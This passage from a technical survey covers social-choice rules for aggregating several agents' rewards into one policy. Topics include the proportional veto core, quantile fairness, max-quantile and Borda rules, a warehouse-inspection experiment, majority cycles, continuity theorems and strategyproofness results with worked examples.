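A rule can satisfy anonymity and Pareto efficiency and still give a minority nothing. Plurality satisfies both in the three-action example, yet it chooses $a$, agent 3's worst policy. Stronger conditions guarantee small groups some influence, and can also be used to measure how well other rules protect those groups.

### A veto in proportion to size

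In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed that x per cent of the voters should be able to veto roughly x per cent of the alternatives. A coalition can block an alternative if all its members prefer every alternative in some set to the blocked one, and the coalition has enough vetoes to eliminate everything outside that set. The proportional veto core is the set of alternatives that no coalition can block.

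*Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) gives an example with five voters and six candidates in which a coalition has one veto per member.

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | U, V, Y, Z, X, W |
| 2 | U, V, W, X, Y, Z |
| 3 | U, W, Y, Z, X, V |
| 4 and 5 | V, W, X, Y, Z, U |

Each voter can veto the candidate they rank last, which eliminates W, Z, V and U. Voters 2, 4 and 5 can together block Y, because they all prefer V, W and X to Y and their three vetoes are enough to eliminate the other three candidates, U, Y and Z. This leaves only X in the core. No voter ranks X above third, while three of the five rank U first, so a rule that always chooses from the core cannot always elect a majority's favourite.

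Alamdari and colleagues apply the same idea to policies, with volume in place of the number of candidates. A coalition $T$ can block a policy if there is a set $B$ of policies that all its members prefer, and

$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}(B)}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{O})} \ge 1 - \frac{|T|}{n} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. So 60 per cent of the agents can block a policy if they agree that slightly more than 40 per cent of the volume is better.

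In the three-action example, agent 3 alone can block a policy if it prefers more than two thirds of the volume to that policy. Agents 1 and 2 together need only a third. All three together can block any inefficient policy, because they all prefer some region of positive size to it. With a negligible tolerance, the core consists of the mixtures of $a$ and $c$ that play $c$ between 61 and 91 per cent of the time.

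| Rule | Weight on $c$ (the rest on $a$) | Who can block the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0% | Agent 3 |
| 0.9-approval | 50% | Agent 3 |
| Highest minimum return | 77% | Nobody |
| Nash product, with a fallback worth 0 | 83% | Nobody |
| Max-quantile | 88% | Nobody |
| Borda, highest normalised sum | 100% | Agents 1 and 2 |

Agents 1 and 2 can block Borda's winner because they prefer 40 per cent of the volume to it. The core protects large groups as well as small ones, and here the compromise $c$ is too favourable to agent 3.

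### Taking turns to veto

Alamdari and colleagues find a policy in the core by letting the agents take turns removing policies, a method they adapt from work on training one shared model for many data owners. Each agent removes the remaining policies that give it the lowest returns, until it has removed slightly less than $1/n$ of the original volume. A binary search finds the return below which to cut. After the last turn, the algorithm picks the remaining policy with the highest sum of returns.

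The agents together remove less than the whole volume, so some policies always remain. No coalition $T$ can block any of them. Suppose the members of $T$ all prefer the policies in $B$ to a surviving policy $\pi$. Each member removes policies from the bottom of its own ranking and never reaches $\pi$, so it removes nothing in $B$. If each agent removes $1/n - \epsilon/(n+1)$ of the volume, the members of $T$ together remove more than $|T|/n - \epsilon$. That leaves less than $1 - |T|/n + \epsilon$ for $B$, which is too little for $T$ to block $\pi$.

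The order of turns affects the result, so the algorithm violates anonymity. In the three-action example, it plays $c$ about 91 per cent of the time if agent 3 goes last, and 61 per cent if agent 1 or 2 does. Only about a third of the volume is left by the final turn, and the last agent removes nearly all of it, keeping only the part it likes best.

Veto by consumption, which Kondratev and Ianovski study for finite lists, has no such order. All the voters eat candidates at the same speed from the bottom of their rankings, moving up whenever they finish one. The last candidate left wins. If the three agents cut away volume simultaneously in this way, they end with a policy that plays $c$ about 72 per cent of the time.

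Alternatives that nobody wants can still change the core. Kondratev and Ianovski show that adding enough candidates whom every voter ranks last enlarges the core until it contains every Pareto-efficient candidate, because a coalition must then eliminate more candidates before it can block a serious one. Similarly for policies, adding a fourth action worth 0 to everybody extends the core of the three-action example at both ends. The core then runs from a mixture with only 41 per cent $c$ and the rest $a$, through $c$ itself, to a mixture with 19 per cent $b$ and the rest $c$. In a finite election, such additions do not affect veto by consumption, because all the voters eat the useless candidates first. That argument fails for policies, because the useless action also appears in mixtures that some agents like and others do not.

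### When the alternatives are too many to list

Chooi and colleagues show why infinite sets may need the tolerance $\epsilon$. Suppose the alternatives are the whole numbers from 1 up, the number $k$ has weight $1/2^k$, and every voter prefers larger numbers. Without a tolerance, the voters can jointly block every number, because they all prefer the next one. An occupancy polytope avoids this problem because it includes its boundary and returns vary continuously on it, so some policies stay in the core even as $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero.

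With a positive tolerance, the core provably always contains at least a share $\epsilon$ of the alternatives. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, about 30 random draws are enough to include a member of the core with 95 per cent probability.

Identifying a member takes many more draws. Their algorithm draws a sample of alternatives, then repeatedly picks a random voter and removes that voter's least favourite from the sample, until one is left. For the same tolerance and probability, their formula gives a sample size of about 10,800. This size grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$ and does not depend on the number of voters or alternatives. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth by more than a logarithmic factor.

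For policies, this method would replace volume calculations with random draws, provided the draws are uniform over the polytope. The remaining policy would usually be inefficient, but the designer could then look for an efficient policy that gives every agent at least as much. The improved policy would also be in the core, since any coalition that could block it could have blocked the original.

The tolerance can also be used to score a winner. Chooi and colleagues define an alternative's critical $\epsilon$ as the smallest tolerance at which it belongs to the core, so lower is better. In the three-action example, the critical $\epsilon$ is 0.07 for $c$ and 0.33 for $a$.

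They used this score to compare voting rules on six political topics. For each topic, a language model played 100 voters with different personas. It wrote one statement per voter and ranked all 100 statements for each voter. They applied each rule to only 20 voters and 20 statements at a time. On abortion, the mean critical $\epsilon$ was 0.0008 for veto by consumption, 0.0075 for Borda, 0.0108 for Schulze's rule, 0.0203 for instant-runoff voting and 0.0865 for plurality. The order was the same on every topic and in real preference data. On all six topics, plurality did worse than choosing a statement at random. Borda thus came close to the core in practice, although it does not guarantee that the winner is in the core.

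Alternatives need not be measured by uniform volume. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) weights each candidate by its share of the votes when every voter approves $k$ candidates. If voters approve everyone, all the weights are equal and the result is Moulin's core. If they approve only their favourite, the core protects minorities less but comes with a guarantee about average satisfaction. Suppose voters and candidates are points in a space, and voters prefer nearer candidates. The total distance from the voters to any winner in this core is then at most three times the smallest possible total, and no deterministic rule that uses only rankings can guarantee a smaller multiple.

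Two papers from November 2026 define veto cores for outcomes other than a single winner. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* does so for committees, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* does so for whole rankings.

### The same minimum for every agent

The veto core protects individuals less as the group grows. One agent among ten can block only policies below its 0.1 quantile, and one among a thousand only those below its 0.001 quantile. Quantile fairness instead sets a minimum that does not depend on the number of agents. A policy is $q$-quantile fair if $F_i(J_i(\pi)) \ge q$ for every agent $i$.

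By Grünbaum's inequality, the polytope's centroid reaches the $1/e$ quantile for every agent, so a $1/e$-quantile fair policy always exists. Alamdari and colleagues give a more exact bound, which depends on the polytope's dimension $D$. If $\bar d$ is the centroid, then

$$F_i(\langle \bar d, R_i\rangle) \ge \left(\frac{D}{D+1}\right)^D \ge \frac{1}{e}.$$

The middle expression is 1/2 for a segment and 4/9 for a triangle, and it falls towards $1/e$ as the dimension grows.

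The worst shape for an agent is a cone with its tip at the agent's least favourite policy. A cone's centre of mass lies $D/(D+1)$ of the way from the tip to the base. The part between the tip and the centre is therefore a smaller copy of the cone, with $(D/(D+1))^D$ of its volume.

To prove that no other shape is worse, we keep the slice through the centroid and replace the part below it with a cone of equal volume. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the width of the slices (the $(D-1)$th root of their size) is a concave function of the return, so the cone reaches at least as far down as the original. We then extend the sides of the cone upwards until the upper part also has its original volume. By the same concavity, this part is at least as wide as before and no taller. Both changes shift volume towards lower returns, so the new centroid is no higher than the old one. The share of volume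 below the old centroid is unchanged, so it is at least the share below the new centroid, which is $(D/(D+1))^D$.

Alamdari and colleagues also give an example to show that the bound cannot be improved, but its rewards are the reverse of what it needs. It has one state, $\ell$ actions and $\ell$ agents, each of whom values a different action at 1 and the rest at 0. Every policy gives some agent a return of at most $1/\ell$. They calculate the share of policies that give this agent at least $1/\ell$, but their definition of fairness uses the share that give the agent at most $1/\ell$. With three actions, a policy that plays each equally often puts every agent at the 5/9 quantile, above the supposed limit of 4/9.

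Reversing the rewards repairs the example. Suppose each agent wants to avoid a different action, which it values at 0, and values the others at 1. Every policy plays some action at least $1/\ell$ of the time. The agent who wants to avoid that action then has a quantile of at most

$$\left(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-1}.$$

With three actions, no policy can put all three agents above 4/9, so the theorem is correct.

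Quantile fairness comes from the division of indivisible goods. *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023) compares each agent's bundle with a random one that includes each good with probability $1/n$. It shows that every agent can be guaranteed a constant quantile, $1/(2e)$, if a conjecture of Paul Erdős about families of overlapping sets holds. The bound for policies, $1/e$, was twice as high. *Thinned Quantile Shares are Universally Feasible* (Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran, 2026) has since raised the guarantee for goods to $1/e$, assuming a stronger version of the conjecture. It also proves an unconditional guarantee against a weaker benchmark, in which the random bundle includes each good less often. Policies still have the advantage of reaching $1/e$ against the original benchmark without any conjecture.

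For goods, too, it is impossible to do better than $1/e$, and the formula is the same. If $n$ agents each want at least one of $n-1$ goods, at least one agent must receive nothing, and a random bundle is empty with probability $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$.

### The max-quantile rule

The centroid ignores the agents' preferences, so a much fairer policy may exist. The max-quantile rule searches for the highest $q$ that some policy can give every agent. It tries a value of $q$, computes the return each agent needs to reach it, and uses a linear program to check whether one policy can provide all these returns. It then raises or lowers $q$ accordingly.

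In the three-action example, the rule equalises the quantiles of agents 1 and 2 with that of agent 3. On the edge from $a$ to $c$, this requires $1-0.4s^2 = 0.9s^2$, where $s$ is the weight on $c$. The solution plays $c$ about 88 per cent of the time and $a$ otherwise. Every agent's quantile is then 0.69, but agents 1 and 2 get a return of 0.65 while agent 3 gets 0.79.

This policy also has a high Borda score. Every agent's quantile is 0.69, so the score must be at least 69 per cent of the best possible one, and it is actually 99 per cent (2.08 against 2.1). But a high Borda score does not guarantee any agent a minimum quantile. If agent 3 valued $c$ at 0.75, Borda would choose $a$, leaving agent 3 with a quantile of 0.

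Max-quantile ignores how many agents want something. Suppose there are two actions, each listed only once, and 99 agents want $a$ while one wants $b$. Max-quantile plays each action half the time. The veto core, with a negligible tolerance, contains only the policy that plays $a$ 99 per cent of the time. Which result is fairer depends on whether the designer wants to protect individuals or to give groups influence in proportion to their size.

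### A share for every first choice

With two opposed camps, the veto core gives each action a share of the time equal to the share of agents who want it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar requirement for any number of alternatives, called population-proportional alignment. If a share $w_k$ of the population ranks alternative $k$ first, the policy must choose $k$ with probability at least $\alpha w_k$. The factor $\alpha$ must be positive but may depend on the preferences.

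Random dictatorship, which picks an agent at random and follows its first choice, achieves $\alpha = 1$. In the three-action example, it plays $a$ two-thirds of the time and $b$ one-third, which gives the three agents 0.67, 0.67 and 0.33. Playing $c$ five-sixths of the time and $a$ otherwise keeps the first two agents' values at 0.67 and raises agent 3's from 0.33 to 0.75.

Any other rule with a positive $\alpha$ has the same difficulty, because it must sometimes play $a$ and sometimes $b$, and every policy that does so is inefficient in this example. Kim and colleagues can combine proportionality with a Pareto condition only because their condition compares pure alternatives, not lotteries over them.

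Their method uses pairwise comparisons, which do not fully determine first choices. The comparisons in the three-action example would be the same if the agents' rankings were $a,b,c$; $a,c,b$; and $c,b,a$, although nobody would then rank $b$ first. However, the share of people who rank an alternative first cannot exceed the share who prefer it to its strongest rival. This upper limit is 2/3 for $a$ and 1/3 each for $b$ and $c$. The method plays the alternatives in proportion to these limits, so it plays $a$ 50 per cent of the time and $b$ and $c$ 25 per cent each. In the example, $a$ and $b$ therefore each get three quarters of their proportional share.

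Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred the films recommended by standard reward learning to a random film 78 per cent of the time, but it gave no probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. The proportional method won only 60 per cent of such comparisons, but gave every film at least 49 per cent of its proportional share on average across the trials. Their method has a parameter that moves the outcome gradually between these extremes.

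### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues compared six rules on the warehouse problem. An inspection returns a warehouse to normal. Without one, it moves from normal to risky, and from risky to incident, with probabilities drawn at random between 0.5 and 0.8. Each inspection gives every agent a penalty of 1. An agent also receives a larger penalty at each step for every warehouse on its list that has an incident and is not inspected. This penalty is a base value between 100 and 250, which depends on the warehouse, multiplied by a random factor for each agent. The factor ranges from 0.25 to the number of agents, so with ten agents one agent's penalties can be 40 times another's.

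In one version, five agents each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten agents each care about a random selection of warehouses. The results are averages over ten random instances of each version.

Two measures summarise the agents' returns, which are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index is half the average difference between two agents' returns, divided by the average return, so it is 0 when all returns are equal. In the three-action example it is 0.10 for $c$ and 0.33 for $a$. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it is 0 if any agent's rescaled return is 0.

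| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| 0.8-approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 0.9-approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

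Max-quantile gave the most equal results in both versions. With five agents, its lead over Borda was too small to distinguish from chance. With ten agents, the lead was clear, but Borda's Nash welfare was higher by little more than the standard error.

The 0.9-approval rule produced more equality than the 0.8 version, possibly because many agents could reach either threshold and the higher one limited how far the tie-break could favour some of them. Raising the threshold further must eventually reduce equality, because plurality, which corresponds to a threshold of 1, was ideal for one agent and ignored almost all the others.

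The poor scores of the utilitarian and egalitarian rules are weak evidence about those principles, because both rules used raw returns, which the random factors distort, while the two measures use rescaled returns. Both rules favour agents with large penalties, the egalitarian rule because such agents look worse off. If the egalitarian rule had used rescaled returns, it would by definition have given the worst-off agent at least as much as any other rule in the table. The comparison also omits relative utilitarianism, which adds up rescaled returns.

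All the results come from one environment, where compromise is fairly easy because an inspector can divide time between warehouses. If the agents had incompatible goals, the differences between the rules might be larger, or the ranking might change. Alamdari and colleagues did not include their veto core algorithm in the comparison. They also did not test any axioms, for example by checking whether the winner changed when they removed or duplicated an action or changed one agent's rewards.

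## Majority winners, continuity and truthful reporting

The proportional veto core lets a coalition block a policy only if its members agree on a large enough region of better ones. Majority voting requires much less agreement, because a policy loses if more than half of the agents prefer the same alternative. In the three-action example, $a$ never loses a majority vote because it is the favourite of two of the three agents. When agents' interests vary more, every policy may lose to some other policy.

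### Majority cycles

Suppose agent 1 keeps its values, and the other two agents have the same pattern of values shifted round the actions.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |

Now $a$ beats $c$, $c$ beats $b$ and $b$ beats $a$, each by two votes to one. Every policy, including a randomised one, loses to some other policy, because it plays some action part of the time, and moving a little of that probability to the action that beats it benefits two agents. For example, if an equal mixture shifts ten percentage points from $b$ to $c$, agent 1 gains 0.06, agent 2 gains 0.04 and agent 3 loses 0.10.

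The result then depends on who arranges the votes. A mixture of 42 per cent $a$, 45 per cent $b$ and 13 per cent $c$ beats $a$, the equal mixture beats that mixture, and $a$ beats the equal mixture. In 1976 Richard McKelvey considered outcomes in two or more dimensions, where each agent prefers outcomes closer to its ideal point. He proved that if every outcome loses a majority vote to some other, then some sequence of majority votes leads from any outcome to any other.

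Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of agents, an interior outcome that is one agent's ideal is unbeaten only if the others form pairs who want to move in exactly opposite directions. This cannot happen on an occupancy polytope, because an agent with linear returns has no ideal policy in the interior unless it is indifferent between all policies. Along any direction in which no agent is indifferent, a majority of an odd number of agents wants to move one way or the other. Both moves are possible from an interior policy, so a majority prefers some other policy to it. The same argument works along each face and edge, so only a deterministic policy can be unbeaten unless some agent is indifferent along a whole edge.

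A deterministic policy that beats every other deterministic policy may still lose to a mixture. Suppose agent 1 likes $a$ best, agent 2 likes $b$ best and agent 3 likes $c$ best, and agents 1 and 2 each get a return of 0.4 from $c$. Then $c$ beats $a$ and $b$ by two votes to one. But an even mixture of $a$ and $b$ gives agents 1 and 2 a return of 0.5 each, so it beats $c$.

Maximal lotteries avoid such cycles by having agents compare the actions drawn instead of expected returns. *Open Problem in Voting Theory* conjectures that randomising over lotteries can do the same for agents who care about expected utility. Under this conjecture, there is always a distribution over lotteries that no rival distribution beats when a random agent compares one draw from each. For a finite list of lotteries, this follows from the standard theory of two-player games. But the full set of lotteries is infinite,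 and a tiny change in a lottery can flip an agent's vote, so the standard theorem does not apply.

### A majority of 64 per cent

Requiring a larger majority to replace a policy makes unbeaten policies easier to find. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that one always exists in $D$ dimensions if a challenger needs more than a share $D/(D+1)$ of the votes. For a triangle, a challenger needs more than two thirds, which none gets in the cycle above. The warehouse problem has 1,215 dimensions, so a challenger needs more than 99.9 per cent, which with ten agents means all of them.

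Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in 1988 that 64 per cent is enough in any number of dimensions if the agents' preferences are spread out in a suitable way, and they extended the result in 1991. For policies, the argument is short. Let $\bar R$ be the average of the agents' reward vectors and $d^*$ the best policy for it, which is also the policy with the highest sum of returns. An agent with rewards $R$ votes for a challenger $d$ over $d^*$ exactly when

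$$\langle d - d^*, R\rangle > 0.$$

Each challenger therefore cuts the space of reward vectors along a flat surface, with its supporters on one side. The average $\bar R$ is not on the supporters' side, because $d^*$ is optimal for $\bar R$. A version of Grünbaum's inequality then implies that at least $1/e$ of the agents, about 36.8 per cent, do not support the challenger. So no challenger gets more than about 63.2 per cent of the votes.

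The bound on quantile fairness comes from the same inequality, but here the cut divides the agents by which of two policies they prefer, rather than dividing the policies by one agent's preferences. The 64 per cent result therefore requires the density of the agents' reward vectors to be log-concave (its logarithm is a concave function). Normal distributions and uniform distributions over convex regions are log-concave, but the distribution of a population divided into separate camps is not. If the three agents in the cycle stand for three equally large camps, two thirds of the population will prefer another policy whichever one is chosen.

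The average also depends on the scale of each agent's rewards, although the votes do not. A designer may use any scales that make the density log-concave, and no majority of 64 per cent or more will then prefer another policy to the one with the highest sum on those scales. The 0-to-1 scale of relative utilitarianism seldom makes the density log-concave. With three actions, the reward vectors on that scale lie on the outline of a hexagon, which is not convex, so the density cannot be log-concave unless all agents share the same best and worst actions.

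### Small changes in rewards

A rule is continuous if small changes in the agents' rewards lead to small changes in its result. Volumetric Borda is not continuous. In the original three-action example, suppose agent 3's value for $c$ falls gradually from 0.9. When it drops below 0.8, the winner switches from $c$ to $a$, and agent 3's return falls from 0.8 to 0. The max-quantile rule plays $c$ about 91 per cent of the time on both sides of that point.

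Graciela Chichilnisky proved in 1980 that continuity conflicts with two very mild conditions when a rule has to produce a preference for the group. We exclude agents who are indifferent between all policies. Once we ignore the parts of a reward function that do not affect the ranking, two reward functions that rank every policy the same way differ only in length. Each preference is therefore a direction in the space of the polytope, or equivalently a point on a sphere. When the polytope is a triangle, the sphere is a circle, and agents 1 and 3 of the original example are about 149 degrees apart on it.

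By her theorem, no rule that combines two or more such directions into one group direction can be all of continuous, anonymous and unanimous in two or more dimensions. A rule is unanimous if the group adopts any direction that all the agents share.

The proof for two agents with preferences on a circle works by counting turns. If agent 1's preference goes once round the circle while agent 2's stays fixed, the group's preference moves continuously and ends where it began, so it makes some whole number of turns, $k$. By anonymity, turning only agent 2's preference also produces $k$ turns, so turning one and then the other produces $2k$. These successive turns can be gradually deformed into a joint turn in which the two preferences are always identical. A whole number cannot change gradually, so the joint turn also produces $2k$ turns of the group's preference. But unanimity requires the group's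 preference to turn exactly once when the agents turn together, and no whole number satisfies $2k = 1$. For $n$ agents the equation is $nk = 1$.

Relative utilitarianism fails continuity when the agents' preferences cancel out. If two agents value $a$, $b$ and $c$ at (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5), each option's total is 1, so the group is indifferent and its preference has no direction. Raising one agent's value for $c$ to 0.51 makes $c$ the group's favourite, and lowering it to 0.49 makes $c$ the group's last choice.

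The theorem requires every direction to be a possible preference. If a designer knows that all agents will rank two particular policies the same way, the agents' rewards cannot cancel out, and relative utilitarianism varies continuously. The theorem also requires a finite number of agents. In *Social Choice with Infinite Populations*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1997) construct continuous, Pareto efficient and non-dictatorial rules for infinitely many agents. These rules are limits of dictatorial ones, and where the individual preferences converge, the group adopts their limit. No finite number of agents can change that limit, so these rules are of little help to a designer who has only ten agents.

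The theorem does not cover a rule that outputs only a policy, because the rule's outputs lie in a convex polytope, where there is always a policy halfway between any two others. Exact unanimity still conflicts with continuity. If all the agents have the same rewards and their favourite gradually changes from $a$ to $c$, the best policy jumps from one corner to the other. But both policies give the same return at the jump, so no agent loses any return.

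A designer can remove the discontinuity, for example by maximising the sum of normalised returns minus a small multiple $\epsilon$ of $\sum d(s,a)^2$. The penalty makes the winner unique, and the winner then varies continuously with the rewards. The rule remains anonymous and affine invariant, and the sum of normalised returns is at most $\epsilon$ below its maximum.

### Gaining by misreporting

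A rule is strategyproof if no agent can raise its own expected return by reporting false rewards, whatever the others report. None of the four rules below is strategyproof. In the original example, agent 1 values $c$ at 0.6. The table shows what happens if it reports 0.4 while the others report truthfully. 0.9-approval breaks ties by the normalised sum.

| Rule | Result if agent 1 is truthful | Result if it reports 0.4 | Agent 1's true return |
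|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | $c$ | $a$ | 0.60 → 1.00 |
| Highest normalised sum | $c$ | $a$ | 0.60 → 1.00 |
| 0.9-approval | 50% $a$, 50% $c$ | $a$ | 0.80 → 1.00 |
| Max-quantile | 12% $a$, 88% $c$ | 18% $a$, 82% $c$ | 0.65 → 0.67 |

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if voters in an ordinary election may have any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rules without randomisation are dictatorships. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for policy aggregation.

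Part of the answer was already known, because a policy for a one-state problem is a lottery over actions. In an unpublished paper from 1980, Aanund Hylland studied rules that map the agents' full utility functions to a lottery. *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2007) states his theorem for three or more alternatives and agents who each have a single favourite. A rule is strategyproof and unanimous if and only if it is a random dictatorship, which picks an agent with fixed probabilities and chooses that agent's favourite. Unanimity here means only that an alternative is certain to win if it is every agent's favourite.

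One step of their argument shows why compromises get little or no probability. Suppose agent 1's favourite is $a$, and agent 2 values $b$ at 1, $a$ at 0.99 and $c$ at 0. If agent 2 claimed that $a$ was its favourite, $a$ would be chosen for certain and agent 2 would get 0.99. Reporting truthfully must give agent 2 at least as much, so the rule can give $c$ a probability of at most 1 per cent. Further steps are meant to show that the split between $a$ and $b$ is fixed in advance, and that $c$ gets no probability even when both agents like it. In a correction under the same title, Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008) admit that one of these steps is faulty and that they can repair it only with an additional assumption. The theorem itself rests on the proofs by Hylland and by Shasikanta Nandeibam.

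Hylland's theorem also applies to problems with several states if the polytope is a simplex, because every policy is then a unique mixture of the corners and an agent can assign any values to those corners. The guard's triangle is an example.

### The cost of random dictatorship

Each action that random dictatorship might draw is efficient because it is some agent's favourite, but the lottery over these actions need not be. The lottery is inefficient in the three-action example, and whenever it can draw either of two actions, every agent values one of them at 1 and the other at 0, and a third action is worth more than 0.5 to all of them. This can happen whenever at least two agents have positive weight. With one state and three or more actions, a strategyproof rule that is always Pareto efficient in expected return must therefore be a plain dictatorship, which confirms the conjecture in that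 case.

The losses can be very large. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters who each have a different favourite among 1,001 alternatives and all rank the remaining one second. Random dictatorship never chooses this shared second choice. If each voter values their favourite at 1, the second choice at 0.9 and everything else at 0, random dictatorship gives each voter an average of 0.001, while the second choice would give them 0.9. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar construction to prove that no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best average return for $k$ people.

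Ties are a further problem for random dictatorship. In the warehouse problem, an agent who cares about only one warehouse may have many equally good favourites, and one of them has to be chosen. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no way of choosing keeps the rule both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker definition of strategyproofness.

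Ruling out near-ties in utility leaves a little room for compromise. Dutta and colleagues assume that any two different utilities differ by at least $\eta$. For two agents and three alternatives, they construct a strategyproof rule that gives a compromise alternative up to $\eta/(1+\eta)$ of the probability if both agents value it at 0.5 or more. With $\eta = 0.1$, the maximum is about 9 per cent. As $\eta$ shrinks, any convergent sequence of strategyproof and unanimous rules approaches a random dictatorship.

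Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, asks which agents have no reason to lie under rules that use only rankings. One such rule chooses an alternative with certainty if all but $k$ agents rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. It is strategyproof for agents whose utility gap between their first and second choices is at least $k$ times the gap between their second choice and the worst. With three actions and $k = 1$, an agent must value its second choice at no more than 0.5. The three agents in the example do not meet this condition because they value theirs at 0.6 and 0.9.

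Lederer also finds that, with four or more alternatives, no strategyproof rule always picks the alternative that majorities prefer to every other one whenever one exists, even if each ranking comes with only one possible utility function. With three alternatives such a rule exists, provided every agent's utility for its middle alternative is exactly halfway between its utilities for the other two.

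Truthfulness and continuity are also hard to combine. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) shows that a strategyproof rule satisfying a continuity condition can use only the agents' rankings of the alternatives. In a one-state problem, such a rule must therefore treat agent 3 the same way whether the agent values $c$ at 0.9 or 0.1.

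### Voting state by state

For some problems with several states, the conjecture is false in its simplest form. Suppose a process visits three states equally often, whatever the policy does, and each state offers two actions, "left" and "right". The polytope is then a box. If an odd number of agents take a separate majority vote in each state, nobody can gain by lying, because an agent's vote in one state doesn't affect the outcome in the others. This rule is unanimous and has no dictator.

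*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result for models that answer many two-way questions. The possible effects of such a model form a polytope that is symmetric about its centre. The designer can settle each question separately by any rule under which extra votes for an answer never reduce its probability. Random dictatorship is one such rule. A triangle is not symmetric in this way, so the result does not contradict Hylland's theorem.

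State-by-state voting can still leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of three agents gets a reward of 3 for going right in its own state and 1 for going left in either of the other two agents' states.

| Policy | Return of each agent |
|---|---|
| Majority vote in each state (always left) | 0.67 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.78 |
| A coin toss in each state | 0.83 |
| Always right | 1.00 |

Both strategyproof rules do worse than tossing a coin because they ignore how much each agent cares about its own state. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from random dictatorship has no general limit, but it was moderate in their four sets of real preferences, on topics such as kidney allocation and chatbot responses. Those sets contained no extreme minority preferences of this kind.

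Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume a box, and take the median of the agents' rewards in each dimension. Their method is exactly strategyproof if it observes the reported rewards directly, and approximately so if it estimates them from comparisons. They state that its policy approaches the best average return as the number of agents and the amount of data grow, but this requires the median and the average to favour the same policy. In the three-state example, the median agent prefers left in every state but the average favours right, however many copies of the three agents there are.

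### Can agents manipulate inferred rewards?

Alamdari and colleagues reply that manipulation would be difficult if the designer infers rewards from behaviour instead of asking for them. An agent would have to act so that the inferred rewards produce quantiles that lead to a better policy for that agent. With hundreds of states, planning this could be very hard.

Deceiving the designer can be easy in small problems. Suppose the designer assumes that an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{R/0.2}$, where $R$ is the action's reward. A truthful agent 1 picks $c$ about 14 times for every 100 times it picks $a$. To appear to value $c$ at 0.4, it picks $c$ only 5 times for every 100 picks of $a$. It doesn't need to know the volumes of any regions, and it loses no reward by deceiving the designer, since $a$ is its favourite action. If agents instead always choose their best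 action, agent 1 plays only $a$, and its behaviour gives no information, true or false, about how much it values $c$.

The reply is weaker still when people state preferences between pairs of outcomes, as in language model training. Kleine Buening and colleagues model a manipulator as someone who picks a false reward function and answers every comparison according to it. They show that one such person can reduce the average return from nearly its maximum to almost zero under an existing method that adds up the estimated rewards.

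## Axioms when decisions unfold over time

An ordinary election produces one outcome at one time, whereas a policy acts in many states and its rewards come over many steps and depend partly on chance. The designer can also hold another vote along the way. As a result, each decision can be Pareto efficient even though the policy as a whole is not. A policy can also be Pareto efficient in expected returns while one agent ends up with all the losses.

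### Voting separately in each state

State-by-state majority voting is strategyproof in some problems, but it left everyone worse off in the example with three equally frequent states. To see why, we can measure the rewards in each state relative to going right, which changes no agent's ranking of the policies. Going right then gives everyone 0, while going left gives two agents 1 each and the third −3, with a different agent losing in each state. Two of the three agents vote for left every time, so each agent averages (1 + 1 − 3)/3 = −1/3, instead of the 0 they would get from always going right.

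Each vote is efficient on its own because two agents gain from it. The ballots show which action each agent prefers, but not that the loser has three times as much at stake. Volumetric Borda has the same problem when run separately in each state, because it agrees with majority rule when there are only two actions. When run over the whole polytope, it correctly selects the policy of always going right, which has a Borda score of 2 and puts every agent at the 2/3 quantile, while always going left puts every agent at the 1/3 quantile.

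Benoît and Kornhauser (2009), in *Only a Dictatorship is Efficient or Neutral*, prove that replacing majority rule with another way of counting the separate votes would not help. They study elections for several posts, such as sheriff, judge and fire chief, in which the winner of each post depends only on how voters rank the candidates for that post. They assume that preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's preference between two candidates for one post does not depend on who fills the others. If there are at least three posts, or two posts with at least three candidates for one of them, the only rule that always elects a Pareto efficient group of winners is a dictatorship. The published version appeared in 2010 as *Only a dictatorship is efficient*.

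Two posts with two candidates each are an exception if the number of voters is odd. More than half of the voters support each winner, so at least one voter supports both and gets their favourite pair.

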